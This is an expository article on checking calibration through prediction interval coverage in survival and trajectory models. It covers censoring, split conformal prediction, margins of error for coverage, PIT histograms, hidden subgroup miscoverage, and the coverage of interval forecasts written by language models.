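# Prediction interval coverage as a calibration check for survival and trajectory models

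## Prediction intervals, calibration and censoring

A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing one future outcome. A model of hospital data might give a new patient a 90% interval of 1 to 52 months of further life. The stated probability is the interval's nominal level, 1 − α, where α is the probability of a miss (0.1 for a 90% interval). To check the model, an analyst takes cases with known outcomes, calculates the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals, and compares this share, the empirical coverage, with the nominal level. Interval forecasts are common. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) notes that organisers of energy and retail sales forecasting competitions have requested them, as has the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

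Survival times are hard to check this way because some patients are usually still alive when the analyst counts. They also show why people want intervals. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) studied 102 people with incurable cancer newly referred to a Sydney cancer centre. For each patient, a medical oncologist estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. After a median follow-up of 35 months, 86 of the 102 had died. Median survival was 12 months, and the deaths closely followed an exponential curve, on which the number still alive halves every 12 months.

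### Reading an interval from a distribution

If a doctor knows only that a new patient belongs to this group, the exponential curve can serve as the patient's predictive distribution, which spreads probability over all possible survival times instead of naming one. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) calls any prediction of this form a probabilistic forecast. The quantile at level p is the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability p. On an exponential curve with a 12-month median, the 5% quantile is 0.9 months and the 95% quantile is 51.9 months.

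Those two numbers are the ends of the central 90% interval, which leaves 5% of the probability on each side. A one-sided interval leaves the whole 10% on one side. The one that matters most for survival starts at the lower prediction bound, the time that the patient should outlive with 90% probability, which is 1.8 months here. A highest-density interval contains the values with the highest probability density, enough of them to hold 90% of the probability. For a distribution with a single peak, it is the shortest interval at that level. The exponential density is highest at zero, so this interval runs from 0 to 39.9 months. It is 11 months shorter than the central interval and, unlike it, includes death in the first weeks.

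All of these are correct 90% intervals, and which one to use depends on the decision it informs. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, prefer the lower bound when the stakes are high, because a low value means that either the patient is at high risk or there are few comparable cases. *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024) argues that two-sided intervals are more informative for doctors.

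### One patient and the average of many

A confidence interval looks much like a prediction interval, but it gives a range for an unknown average, such as the mean survival of all patients of a certain kind, and it narrows as data accumulate. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the formula for the variance of a patient's estimated mean outcome in clinical models with continuous outcomes. The formula has a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of patients in the data.

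Confidence and prediction intervals can differ greatly, as they do for the exponential curve, which has a mean of 17.3 months. With 100 patients followed until death, a 90% confidence interval for that mean runs from about 14.5 to 20.2 months, and with 10,000 patients from about 17.0 to 17.6. The central 90% prediction interval for the next patient stays at roughly 1 to 52 months in both cases, because more data doesn't reduce the variation between patients. Only about 12% of individual survival times fall between 14.5 and 20.2 months, and about 1% between 17.0 and 17.6. Using the confidence interval as a prediction interval would therefore give worse coverage as the number of patients increased.

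People do make this mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments in which stressing the precision of estimates over the variability of outcomes led to sizable misperceptions, even among experts. The terminology adds to the confusion. *Multiscale spatial relationship‐based model for predicting bladder wall dose in pelvic radiotherapy*, for example, uses "confidence interval" for both the range of a mean and the wider range of a single value.

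### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Let X stand for a patient's covariates, meaning whatever the model knows about the patient (age, tumour type, test results), let Y be the outcome, and let C(X) be the interval that the model produces from X. Marginal coverage is the probability of a hit averaged over the whole population, and an interval method has it at the nominal level when

P(Y in C(X)) = 1 − α.

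Conditional coverage asks for the same probability at each fixed value x of the covariates:

P(Y in C(X) | X = x) = 1 − α.

Theorems usually replace the equals sign with "at least". In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) explain the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with a doctor who tells each patient what range of blood-pressure reduction to expect from a drug. Under marginal coverage at 95%, the doctor is right for 95% of the patients who come to the clinic, but the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. Under conditional coverage, the doctor is right for 95% of each kind of patient.

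Coverage at one nominal level is one aspect of calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, or how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster wants both because a forecast can be calibrated but too vague to use, or sharp but wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

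One of their simulations shows why calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecaster. Each day, μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster sees μ and issues the correct distribution. Another ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' central 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the first forecaster's are 3.3 units wide and the second's are 4.7. A doctor who quotes the whole cohort's survival curve to every patient is like the second forecaster.

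The Sydney oncologists did better than that. Their answers for 90% and 10% of similar patients give each patient a central 80% interval. 10% of patients died before the lower end and 17% outlived the upper end, so about 73% fell inside. Stockler and colleagues call the estimates "well-calibrated but imprecise". The lower end and the median were well calibrated (half the patients lived at least as long as their predicted median). The upper end was somewhat too low, though with 102 patients the percentages have a wide margin of error. The estimates were imprecise in that only 29% of the predicted medians came within a third of the patient's actual survival. Over half the variation in survival times remained unexplained, so intervals had to be wide to allow for it.

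### Survival curves and censoring

Survival models generally describe the predictive distribution by its survival function,

S(t | x) = P(T > t | X = x),

the probability that a patient with covariates x is still alive at time t, where T is the time of death. As Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, explains, it is one minus the usual cumulative distribution function, so it starts at 1 and falls towards 0, and the median survival time is where it crosses one half. Chen also stresses that the clock needs a defined start, such as admission to intensive care, and that it must be the same kind of moment for every patient.

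A central 1 − α prediction interval runs from the time at which S(t | x) falls to 1 − α/2 to the time at which it falls to α/2. For a 90% interval these values are 0.95 and 0.05, which the exponential curve with a 12-month median reaches at 0.9 and 51.9 months. Oncologists often label these points by the share of patients still alive, so their "90th percentile" is a statistician's 10% quantile. Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, use that convention to turn a median of 24 months into three ranges: a worst case of under 6 months, a typical range of 12 to 48 months, and a best case of more than 6 years. They calculate the limits as a quarter, half, twice and three times the median. According to *Voluntary assisted dying*, which draws on several studies of oncologists' estimates, 5–10% of patients died within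 a quarter of their expected survival time and 5–10% lived more than three times their expected survival time. The range from a quarter to three times the median is therefore roughly an 80–90% interval.

Follow-up is often too short for survival curves alone to show the upper end of an 80% prediction interval, which is the time when only 10% of patients are still alive. Of the 21 treatment groups in the melanoma trials that Smith-Uffen and colleagues reviewed, six had not yet reached their median survival. Only one had been followed until 25% of patients were still alive, and none had reached 10%.

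Under right censoring, observation ends before the event, so the analyst knows only that the event comes later. In an example from Candès and colleagues, T is the time from a patient's hospital admission to death, and the censoring time C is the time from admission to the day of the analysis. The data contain the smaller of the two and an indicator of which one it is. In many medical data sets, C is unknown for patients who died, since nobody recorded when their follow-up would otherwise have ended.

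Sixteen of the Sydney patients were censored. Leaving such patients out would remove mostly long survivors, and entering their last follow-up as a date of death would make them look shorter-lived than they are. The figure of 17% for patients who outlived the oncologists' upper limits is a minimum, because more of the 16 may still pass theirs and those who have already done so stay counted. Stockler and colleagues expected a later analysis to show that the oncologists had underestimated how long the longest survivors would live.

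Analysts need an assumption about C to learn anything about T from censored data. They usually assume independent censoring given the covariates, which means that among patients with the same x, the censoring time carries no information about the time of death. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (2022) adopts this assumption because, as is generally the case, the data do not determine the survival distribution without it. The assumption is plausible when observation stops because a trial ends, although the covariates must include the hospital if the trial runs at several hospitals that recruit over different periods. The assumption fails when patients stop coming to appointments because they are getting worse and nothing in x reflects the decline. The records cannot show whether it holds, because the deaths needed to check it were not observed.

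### Forecasts of a whole path

A survival model predicts one number per patient, while a trajectory model predicts a path over time, such as a series of measurements or a sequence of health states (at home, in hospital, dead). Some trajectory models describe the path with a formula and attach a distribution to each time point. Others sample many possible futures for the same patient, and the user reads intervals from the spread of the samples. In a trajectory that includes death, the survival time is the time when the path enters the state "dead".

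*Computerised patient-specific prediction of the recovery profile of upper limb capacity* describes the first kind of forecast for people recovering from a stroke. The model uses a patient's arm-function scores to date to draw a curve of expected recovery over the following months, with 68% and 95% prediction intervals shaded around it. It redraws the curve and intervals as new measurements arrive. Each forecast contains intervals at many time points, so the 95% could apply to each time point separately or to the entire curve.

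### Split conformal prediction

An interval read from a model's own distribution is only as good as the model. Split conformal prediction instead sets the width from errors that the model has actually made. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure, which has three steps in its simplest form:

1. Fit any model on one part of the data.
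2. On the n cases held out from fitting, compute a score for each error, for instance the absolute difference between outcome and prediction.
3. Sort the scores, take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and add and subtract it from each new prediction.

Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Their model predicts the mean of a training sample, 102.77, for every case, and they hold out ten cases to measure its errors. The half-width of a 50% interval is the sixth-smallest absolute error, because 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, which rounds up to 6. That error is 8.24, so the interval is 94.53 to 111.01. (They print 95.54 as the lower end because they stop at the lowest held-out value inside the range.) A 90% interval uses the tenth-smallest error, which is the largest, 25.41. A 95% interval would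 need an eleventh error, and there are only ten, so it has to be infinite.

The "+ 1" makes the method exact in small samples by counting the new case along with the held-out ones. If all n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, and it lands at or below the chosen position with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even for a bad model, which has large errors and so gets wide intervals. The guarantee is for marginal coverage, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that it averages over the held-out sample as well as over new cases, so one unlucky sample can leave the intervals somewhat too narrow.

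Intervals built from absolute errors have the same width for every patient. This suits survival times badly, because survival has less room to vary when the prediction is three months than when it is three years. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two remedies that keep the marginal coverage guarantee. One divides each error by an estimate of the spread for that kind of patient. The other starts from estimated quantiles and moves both ends of the interval outwards or inwards by the same amount.

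The main concern is the assumption of exchangeability, which holds for independent draws from one population but not for a series that drifts over time or a clinic whose treatments change. The melanoma trials show how much a change of treatment can matter, although the rule used there was the set of multiples, not a conformal interval. Those multiples had worked in earlier trials of chemotherapy and targeted drugs. Among patients whose first treatment was a single immunotherapy drug, median survival was about 36 months, so the rule predicted that the first 10% of deaths would occur by 9 months, but they had occurred by 4.4 months. The rule erred in the same direction in all ten immunotherapy groups that had reached median survival.

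Censoring causes a separate problem at step 2, because the error cannot be calculated for a patient who is still alive. The simplest solution is to treat the time to death or censoring, whichever comes first, as the outcome. Survival time is never shorter than this observed time, so a lower bound for the observed time is also valid for survival, but it can be far too low. Candès and colleagues calculate the loss for exponential times. If censoring is as frequent as death, the bound halves, so with a median survival of 12 months, the 90% lower bound drops from 1.8 to 0.9 months, a time that 95% of patients outlive. Candès and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this loss if it must hold for every distribution and assumes only that censoring is independent of survival given the covariates. Their tighter bounds use the probability that a patient with given covariates remains under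 observation past a chosen time. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (2024) extends the conformal approach to intervals that also have an upper bound.

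## Computing empirical coverage and its margin of error

When every outcome is known, an analyst can check any interval method by counting hits, whether the intervals come from a model's own distribution or from split conformal prediction. For n test cases with outcomes Y_i and intervals from L_i to U_i, the empirical coverage is

Ĉ = (1/n) Σ 1{L_i ≤ Y_i ≤ U_i},

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the outcome lies in its interval and 0 if it doesn't.

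### From held-out cases to a percentage

The test cases must have played no part in fitting the model or setting the interval widths, because errors on data that a model has already seen are usually smaller than errors on new cases. The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Issue an interval for each test case, using only what was known at the time of the forecast.
2. Mark each outcome as a hit or a miss, with a fixed rule for outcomes that land exactly on an endpoint (the formula above counts them as hits).
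3. Average the marks.
4. Report the percentage with the nominal level, the number of cases, a margin of error and the typical width.

*A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting* (2026) shows why interval width should be reported along with coverage. It forecasts people's daily screen time and sets 90% intervals from the errors on a random half of the evaluation data. For the next day, the interval was ±24 minutes for a neural network and ±90 minutes for a forecast that repeats the last value. Both had coverage close to 90% on the other half, so coverage alone could not distinguish them. If the random split can put days from the same person in both halves, the measured coverage applies to new days for people whose data helped set the intervals, and coverage for new people could be lower.

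Average coverage also depends on how the analyst weights the cases. *TinyCast* (2026) tests a time series model on 97 combinations of data set and forecast length and weights each combination by its number of scored points, which gives long forecasts the most weight. Equal weights would probably have given higher average coverage, because the model's intervals do not widen enough for predictions further into the future.

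### The binomial margin

Suppose the test cases are independent and each interval contains its outcome with probability p. An indicator equals its own square, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent terms add up, which gives np(1 − p) for the number of hits. Dividing the number of hits by n divides its variance by n², so the standard error of the empirical coverage is

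√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 90% intervals, the standard error of the coverage is 0.3/√n, which is 3 percentage points for 100 cases, 0.95 points for 1,000 cases and 4.2 points for a subgroup of 50. A 95% margin is about twice as wide, so correct 90% intervals will usually show coverage between 84% and 96% on 100 cases, and between 82% and 98% in a subgroup of 50. Coverage of 87% is unremarkable with 100 cases, but with 1,000 it is more than three standard errors below the target. A 95% margin of ±1 point requires about 3,460 cases.

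The same formula applies to the Sydney oncologists' 80% intervals, which contained about 73% of 102 survival times. Setting aside the censored patients, the standard error is 4.4 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 82%. The data are therefore compatible both with correct 80% intervals and with intervals that are much too narrow.

To test whether 90% intervals are correct, the analyst uses p = 0.9 in the standard error formula. To give a range for the true coverage, the analyst usually sets p to the observed share, but this fails near 100%. If all 50 outcomes in a subgroup fall inside their intervals, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true coverage were certain to be 100%. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% range of 92.9% to 100%.

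### Repeated measurements of the same patients

A recovery model might produce prediction intervals for 100 patients at 24 monthly visits each. Treating the 2,400 checks as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, which is far too small. A patient who recovers faster than predicted will probably be above the interval at several visits in a row, so the later misses add little information.

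Let m be the number of visits per patient and ρ the correlation between two hits from the same patient. The variance of one patient's number of hits has two parts: mp(1 − p) from the single visits and m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) from the pairs of visits. Together they make

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies the variance. With 24 visits per patient and ρ = 0.5 it is 12.5, so the 2,400 checks are equivalent to about 192 independent ones and the standard error is 2.2 points. Adding visits soon adds little precision. Two visits per patient are equivalent to 133 independent checks in total, and 24 are equivalent to 192. The total can't exceed 200 (the number of patients divided by ρ) however many visits each patient has, so raising that limit requires more patients.

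The analyst rarely knows ρ, but setting it to 1 gives a rough upper limit on the standard error, because each patient then counts as a single case. *Pythia* (2026) checks 80% intervals from time series models on 1,189,817 outcomes in 12,729 windows of data. Coverage was 74.5–74.8% for one model and 70.6–72.2% for another, depending on how far ahead they forecast. The standard error for the whole test set is about 0.04 points if all outcomes are independent and 0.4 points if each window counts once, so coverage was clearly below 80% for both models.

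Resampling by patient, also called the cluster bootstrap, does not require an estimate of ρ. The analyst draws 100 patients at random with replacement, keeps all 24 visits for each, and calculates the coverage. After a few thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the results serves as the margin of error. A patient drawn twice contributes the same run of hits and misses twice, so the spread of the results reflects the correlation. Resampling single visits would break up these runs and give the 0.6 points again. With few patients, the method tends to give margins that are too narrow because it can only resample those few.

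Clustering can change the conclusion about a model's calibration. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models for 80% intervals on up to 1,459 results, which came from only 36 papers. Vivalt weighted each paper equally, so that papers with many results would not dominate, and computed margins of error from 2,000 bootstrap draws. The lowest coverage among the five better models was 74.7%, and Vivalt could not reject 80% coverage for any of them. If the results had been independent and equally weighted, even the smallest sample, with 862 results, would have had a 95% margin of only 2.7 points, and the 5.3-point shortfall would have been clear evidence of undercoverage.

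### One fitted rule and the average over calibration samples

In split conformal prediction, the hits also depend on each other through the calibration sample, the held-out cases whose errors set the interval width. Marques F. (2023) points out in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that every new interval uses the same cut-off from this sample. If the cut-off happens to be low, all the intervals are too narrow.

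The conformal guarantee averages over such accidents. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCCO*, discuss researchers who look for atypical patients with Huntington disease, defined as those whose test scores fall outside a 90% prediction interval. If many teams each ran a study and built an interval, the intervals would contain 90% of new patients' scores on average. But a single team has only one interval, and if it is too short, the team will label ordinary patients as atypical.

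With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 91st smallest error, and the rule's true coverage is the share of all future errors below it. If errors are independent and have no ties, this share behaves like the 91st smallest of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, so it varies around its average according to a Beta(91, 10) distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general form for n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α as Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

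Beta(91, 10) has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3.0 points. About 45% of calibration samples give a rule with true coverage below 90%, and 5.5% give one below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the lower tail of this distribution shows how often a bad calibration sample occurs.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which is almost the binomial formula, so a calibration set of 100 cases produces about as much spread in coverage as a test set of 100. Marques F. calculates that 128 calibration cases are needed to keep the true coverage within five points of 90% with 95% probability, and 3,448 to keep it within one point. *A Gentle Introduction* suggests about 1,000 for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

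The binomial margin of error is enough for the coverage of one fitted rule on new, independent cases, because the rule is fixed. An analyst judging whether a single result is consistent with a working conformal method has to allow for variation from both the calibration and test samples. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that a finite test set adds binomial variation to the Beta variation from the calibration set. With 100 cases in each sample, the combined standard deviation is 4.2 points.

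Many evaluations split the data at random 100 times or more and report the mean coverage. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends this as a check on the code, since the mean should be close to the nominal level if the program is correct. The mean is a poor guide to the coverage of the rule someone will use, because that rule comes from one split. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), whose predictions are sets of answer options, also reports how much coverage varies between single splits. For one model on English questions with a 90% target, the 95% bootstrap range for coverage was 86.0% to 93.5%, wider than the uncertainty in the mean of 100 splits.

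### Checking every level at once

A model can have correct 90% intervals and incorrect 50% intervals. To check for this, the analyst repeats the count at many nominal levels and plots empirical coverage against nominal level. The coverage curve of a correct model follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that too few outcomes fell inside the intervals. The points are not independent evidence, because an outcome inside the central 50% interval is also inside the central 90% interval.

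Central intervals combine misses above and below the interval, so the curve can hide a bias. A second version of the curve avoids this by plotting the share of outcomes at or below each predicted quantile, which should be 10% for the 10% quantile and so on. *Pythia* reports this share at all nine deciles.

The probability integral transform (PIT) can be used to check coverage at every level with one number per case, the predicted cumulative probability at the observed outcome, F(Y). On the exponential curve with a 12-month median, a patient who dies at 6 months has a PIT value of 0.29, and one who dies at 30 months has a value of 0.82. If F is continuous and correct, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. This is because F(Y) is at most u exactly when Y is at or below the u quantile, which happens with probability u.

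An outcome lies in the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95. *HIMCE* (2026), a method for filling in missing brain-imaging data, calculates coverage directly from PIT values, so differences in computation cannot make the coverage and PIT checks disagree. In a PIT histogram with 20 bars, the middle 18 bars add up to the coverage of the 90% interval.

The table shows how three simple errors change the PIT values when the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution.

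| Predictive distribution | PIT below 0.1 | PIT above 0.9 | Histogram | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | Flat | 90% |
| Standard deviation half the true value | 26% | 26% | U shape | 59% |
| Standard deviation twice the true value | 0.5% | 0.5% | Hump | 99.9% |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | 22% | 4% | Slopes down to the right | 86% |

In the biased case, coverage is only four percentage points too low, which a test with 100 cases would often miss. The bias is easier to see in the histogram, where nearly six times as many outcomes fall in the lowest tenth as in the highest. If the predictions were too low instead of too high, the histogram would slope up to the right.

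These shapes can have other causes. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a forecast-scoring package, says that U shapes "often" come from predictions that are too narrow. They can also come from opposite biases. If the predicted mean is too high by 1 for half the cases and too low by 1 for the other half, about 20% of PIT values fall below 0.1 and about 20% fall above 0.9, even though every predictive distribution has the right width. A flat histogram doesn't prove that a model is correct either. Gneiting and colleagues call it a necessary condition, and all four forecasters in their simulation have nearly flat histograms, though only one issues the correct distribution.

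Chance also makes the bars uneven. With 200 independent cases and ten bars, each bar should hold 20 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so heights between 12 and 28 are ordinary. Repeated measurements of the same patients increase this variation, as they do for coverage, and resampling by patient gives margins of error that account for it.

### Counts and ties

The PIT, F(Y), is not uniform for discrete outcomes, even if the model is correct. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of no hospital readmissions, 30% of one and 10% of two. F(Y) can then only be 0.6, 0.9 or 1, which leaves most of the histogram empty.

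The randomised PIT spreads these values out. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, define it as

Z = F(Y−) + U × [F(Y) − F(Y−)],

where F(Y−) is the predicted probability of an outcome below Y and U is a random number between 0 and 1. A patient with one readmission gets a random value between 0.6 and 0.9. If the model is correct, 30% of such patients land in this range, spread evenly over it, and the full set of values is uniform.

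Because of the random numbers, two analysts can get different histograms from the same data. *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) instead divides each case among the bars its range covers, following a 2009 proposal by Czado and colleagues. The patient with one readmission then adds a third of a case to each of the three bars between 0.6 and 0.9.

Models that sample possible futures also need randomized PIT values, because a finite set of samples leaves gaps between values. If an outcome is above four of nine sampled values, its PIT value is drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.5. *HIMCE* draws from the whole range because using only its lower end can produce false spikes in the histogram.

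Discreteness affects the simple coverage count too. For the readmission model, the 5% quantile is zero and the 95% quantile is two, so the central 90% interval includes every possible outcome and has 100% coverage. Coverage above the nominal level therefore does not indicate a fault here. Coverage also depends on whether outcomes equal to an endpoint count as hits. If they did not, this interval would contain only patients with one readmission, and its coverage would be 30%.

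### Intervals written by language models

The coverage formula uses only endpoints and outcomes, so it also works for intervals that a large language model writes in answer to a question. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 such models on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. They generated the questions from news articles and chose those whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% interval.

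No model reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 points. Even the best model's shortfall is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 could be. The margins would be wider if several questions were about the same event.

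Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, this time with background information but no search. The models gave wider intervals at higher levels, but coverage fell further below the nominal level as that level rose. When they left the 90% level out of the main test's prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2%, so the stated level influences the width. Coverage also depended on the size of the answer. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers over 100,000.

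Because the answers differ so much in size, Qin and Andriushchenko compare widths relative to the true value or on a logarithmic scale. All models tended to give wider intervals when the midpoint was further from the truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals, yet they contained only 68.0% of the answers. GPT-5.1's intervals contained slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4's (74.6%) but did better on the interval score, which combines width with a penalty for misses.

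Later models have come closer to the nominal level on at least one task. In Vivalt's test on economics papers, 80% intervals from Opus 4.6 and four newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, contained 74.7–82.9% of the results, compared with 65.3% for GPT-5.1. Progress between models may explain part of this, but the task matters too, since Opus 4.6 fell 16 points short on *QuantSightBench* but was within the margin of error on Vivalt's questions. Vivalt's prompt told the models to allow for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the effect.

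Coverage was much lower in other tests from the second half of 2026. *CausalDS* (2026) asked 12 models to estimate causal effects from data, and their 95% intervals contained 39% of the true values. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models, mostly at the lowest reasoning settings, to forecast a simulated strategy game. The 90% intervals (5th to 95th percentile) contained 22% to 77% of the outcomes, depending on the model.

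Lee and colleagues caution that misplaced intervals can cause such results just as narrow ones can. Most quantities in their game grow strongly after the models make their forecasts. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time instead of the correct 25%, so the PIT histogram would lean heavily to the right. Widening misplaced intervals may do little to improve coverage. *Predictive Credit* (2026) asked for 80% intervals on the results of machine learning experiments. A fuller explanation in the prompt made the intervals about 21% wider on average, but coverage was 49.3%, compared with 51.4% for a plain description, a difference within the margin of error.

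## How correct average coverage can hide wrong intervals

Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of patients with stable and unstable disease and wants to predict how much each patient's test score will change over a year. The change is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 point for stable patients and 3 points for unstable ones. A model that ignores the difference gives every patient a 90% interval from −3.85 to 3.85.

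For stable patients, the interval extends 3.85 standard deviations each way and contains 99.99% of outcomes. For unstable patients, it extends 1.28 standard deviations and contains 80%. The average is 90%, so an analyst who measures coverage over the whole clinic will find nothing wrong, however many cases there are.

The correct intervals are ±1.645 for stable patients and ±4.935 for unstable ones. Their average width is 6.58, compared with 7.70 for the shared interval. The shared interval is worse for both groups because stable patients get a range more than twice as wide as they need, and unstable patients fall outside theirs twice as often as the stated 10%. A doctor who investigated every change outside the shared interval would investigate almost no stable patients.

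### How far one group can fall below the average

Angelopoulos and colleagues write marginal coverage as a weighted average over K groups:

P(Y in C(X)) = Σ P(X = x_k) × P(Y in C(X) | X = x_k).

The weights are the groups' shares of the population. If the overall miss rate is α, a group with share δ can have a miss rate as high as α/δ, which happens when all the misses are in that group. With 90% intervals, coverage could be as low as 80% in a group that makes up half the population, 50% in a group that makes up a fifth, and zero in a group that makes up a tenth. The unstable patients' 80% coverage is close to the lowest possible for a group of their size.

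Barber and colleagues use the same inequality in the other direction. Issuing 99.5% intervals to everyone guarantees at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, but these intervals would generally be extremely wide.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports a large gap between target and actual coverage in real data. Its models classify chemical compounds and give each one a set of possible labels, meant to include the true label 90% of the time. When a random forest used one conformal cut-off for all compounds, its sets contained the true label for only 64.1% of compounds in the rarer class. A different conformal score raised this to 74.6%, and a separate cut-off for each class raised it further, to 89.1%. The usual summary looked good throughout. With the single cut-off, for example, the model gave a single label to 95% of compounds,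 and 89.7% of those labels were correct.

Unlike the groups in the clinic, the groups here are defined by the outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. Even a perfect model can have low coverage for a rare outcome. If a certain kind of compound belongs to the common class 95% of the time, a set containing only that class is a reasonable 90% prediction set, and it is wrong for every compound in the other 5%. The low coverage still matters to a chemist looking for the rare class, but it is weaker evidence of a bad model than low coverage among patients whose group was known in advance.

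### Flat histograms from wrong forecasts

The interval ±3.85 contains the central 90% of outcomes in the clinic's pooled population, where half the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 3. A forecaster who gives every patient this pooled distribution has correct coverage at every nominal level, as the table shows.

| Nominal level | Interval for everyone | Coverage, stable | Coverage, unstable | Coverage, all |
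|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.08 | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| 80% | ±2.58 | 99% | 61% | 80% |
| 90% | ±3.85 | 99.99% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | ±4.935 | nearly 100% | 90% | 95% |

The PIT histogram is also flat, because the outcome of a randomly chosen patient follows the pooled distribution. The same is true for any population and any ignored covariate. Separate histograms for the two groups would reveal the problem, with a hump for stable patients and a U shape for unstable ones. The PIT value is below 0.1 for 0.5% of stable patients and 19.5% of unstable patients, and the average of the two is 10%.

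The pooled forecaster is like the one in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation that always issues the long-run distribution. They call it "climatological", after the weather forecasts that people build from historical records and often use as a reference. Such a forecast is correct for someone who knows nothing about the individual case. It is a fault at the clinic if the model had access to the patient's disease type but did not use it.

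Flat histograms can also come from forecasts that are all wrong in different ways. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (Hamill, 2001) shows this for weather ensembles, which are sets of predictions made by running a model many times. A rank histogram counts how often the actual weather ranks lowest, second lowest and so on among those predictions, so it is the ensemble version of a PIT histogram.

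Gneiting and colleagues included a forecaster based on Hamill's example in their simulation. Each day the correct forecast is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Hamill's forecaster picks at random from three wrong forecasts, which have a mean 0.5 too high, a mean 0.5 too low, or the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3. The 90% intervals cover about 86% of outcomes for each shifted forecast and 97% for the wide one, an average of 89.4%. Measured coverage was 89.5% over 10,000 simulated days, with a standard error of 0.3 points, so even such a large test could barely distinguish this forecaster from a correct one.

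### When the mix of patients changes

Suppose the clinic's model moves to a hospital where 20% of patients are stable and 80% are unstable. The model and the spread of outcomes in each group are unchanged, but coverage falls from 90% to 84%:

0.2 × 99.99% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%.

At a hospital with 80% stable patients, coverage would be 96%. It falls by two percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of unstable patients. Coverage therefore depends on both the model and the population. Gneiting and colleagues similarly define calibration as a joint property of the predictions and the observed values.

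The separate intervals for each group have 90% coverage under any mix of patients. Resetting the shared interval at the new hospital would widen it to ±4.60 and restore 90% coverage overall, but coverage would be nearly 100% for stable patients and 87.5% for unstable ones. Overall coverage would therefore change again the next time the mix changed.

Split conformal prediction has the same weakness, because patients from two hospitals with different patient mixes are not exchangeable. *CLEAR* (2025), which proposes a different way to calibrate intervals, notes that conformal methods can lose marginal coverage when the covariates shift, even if the distribution of the outcome given the covariates stays the same.

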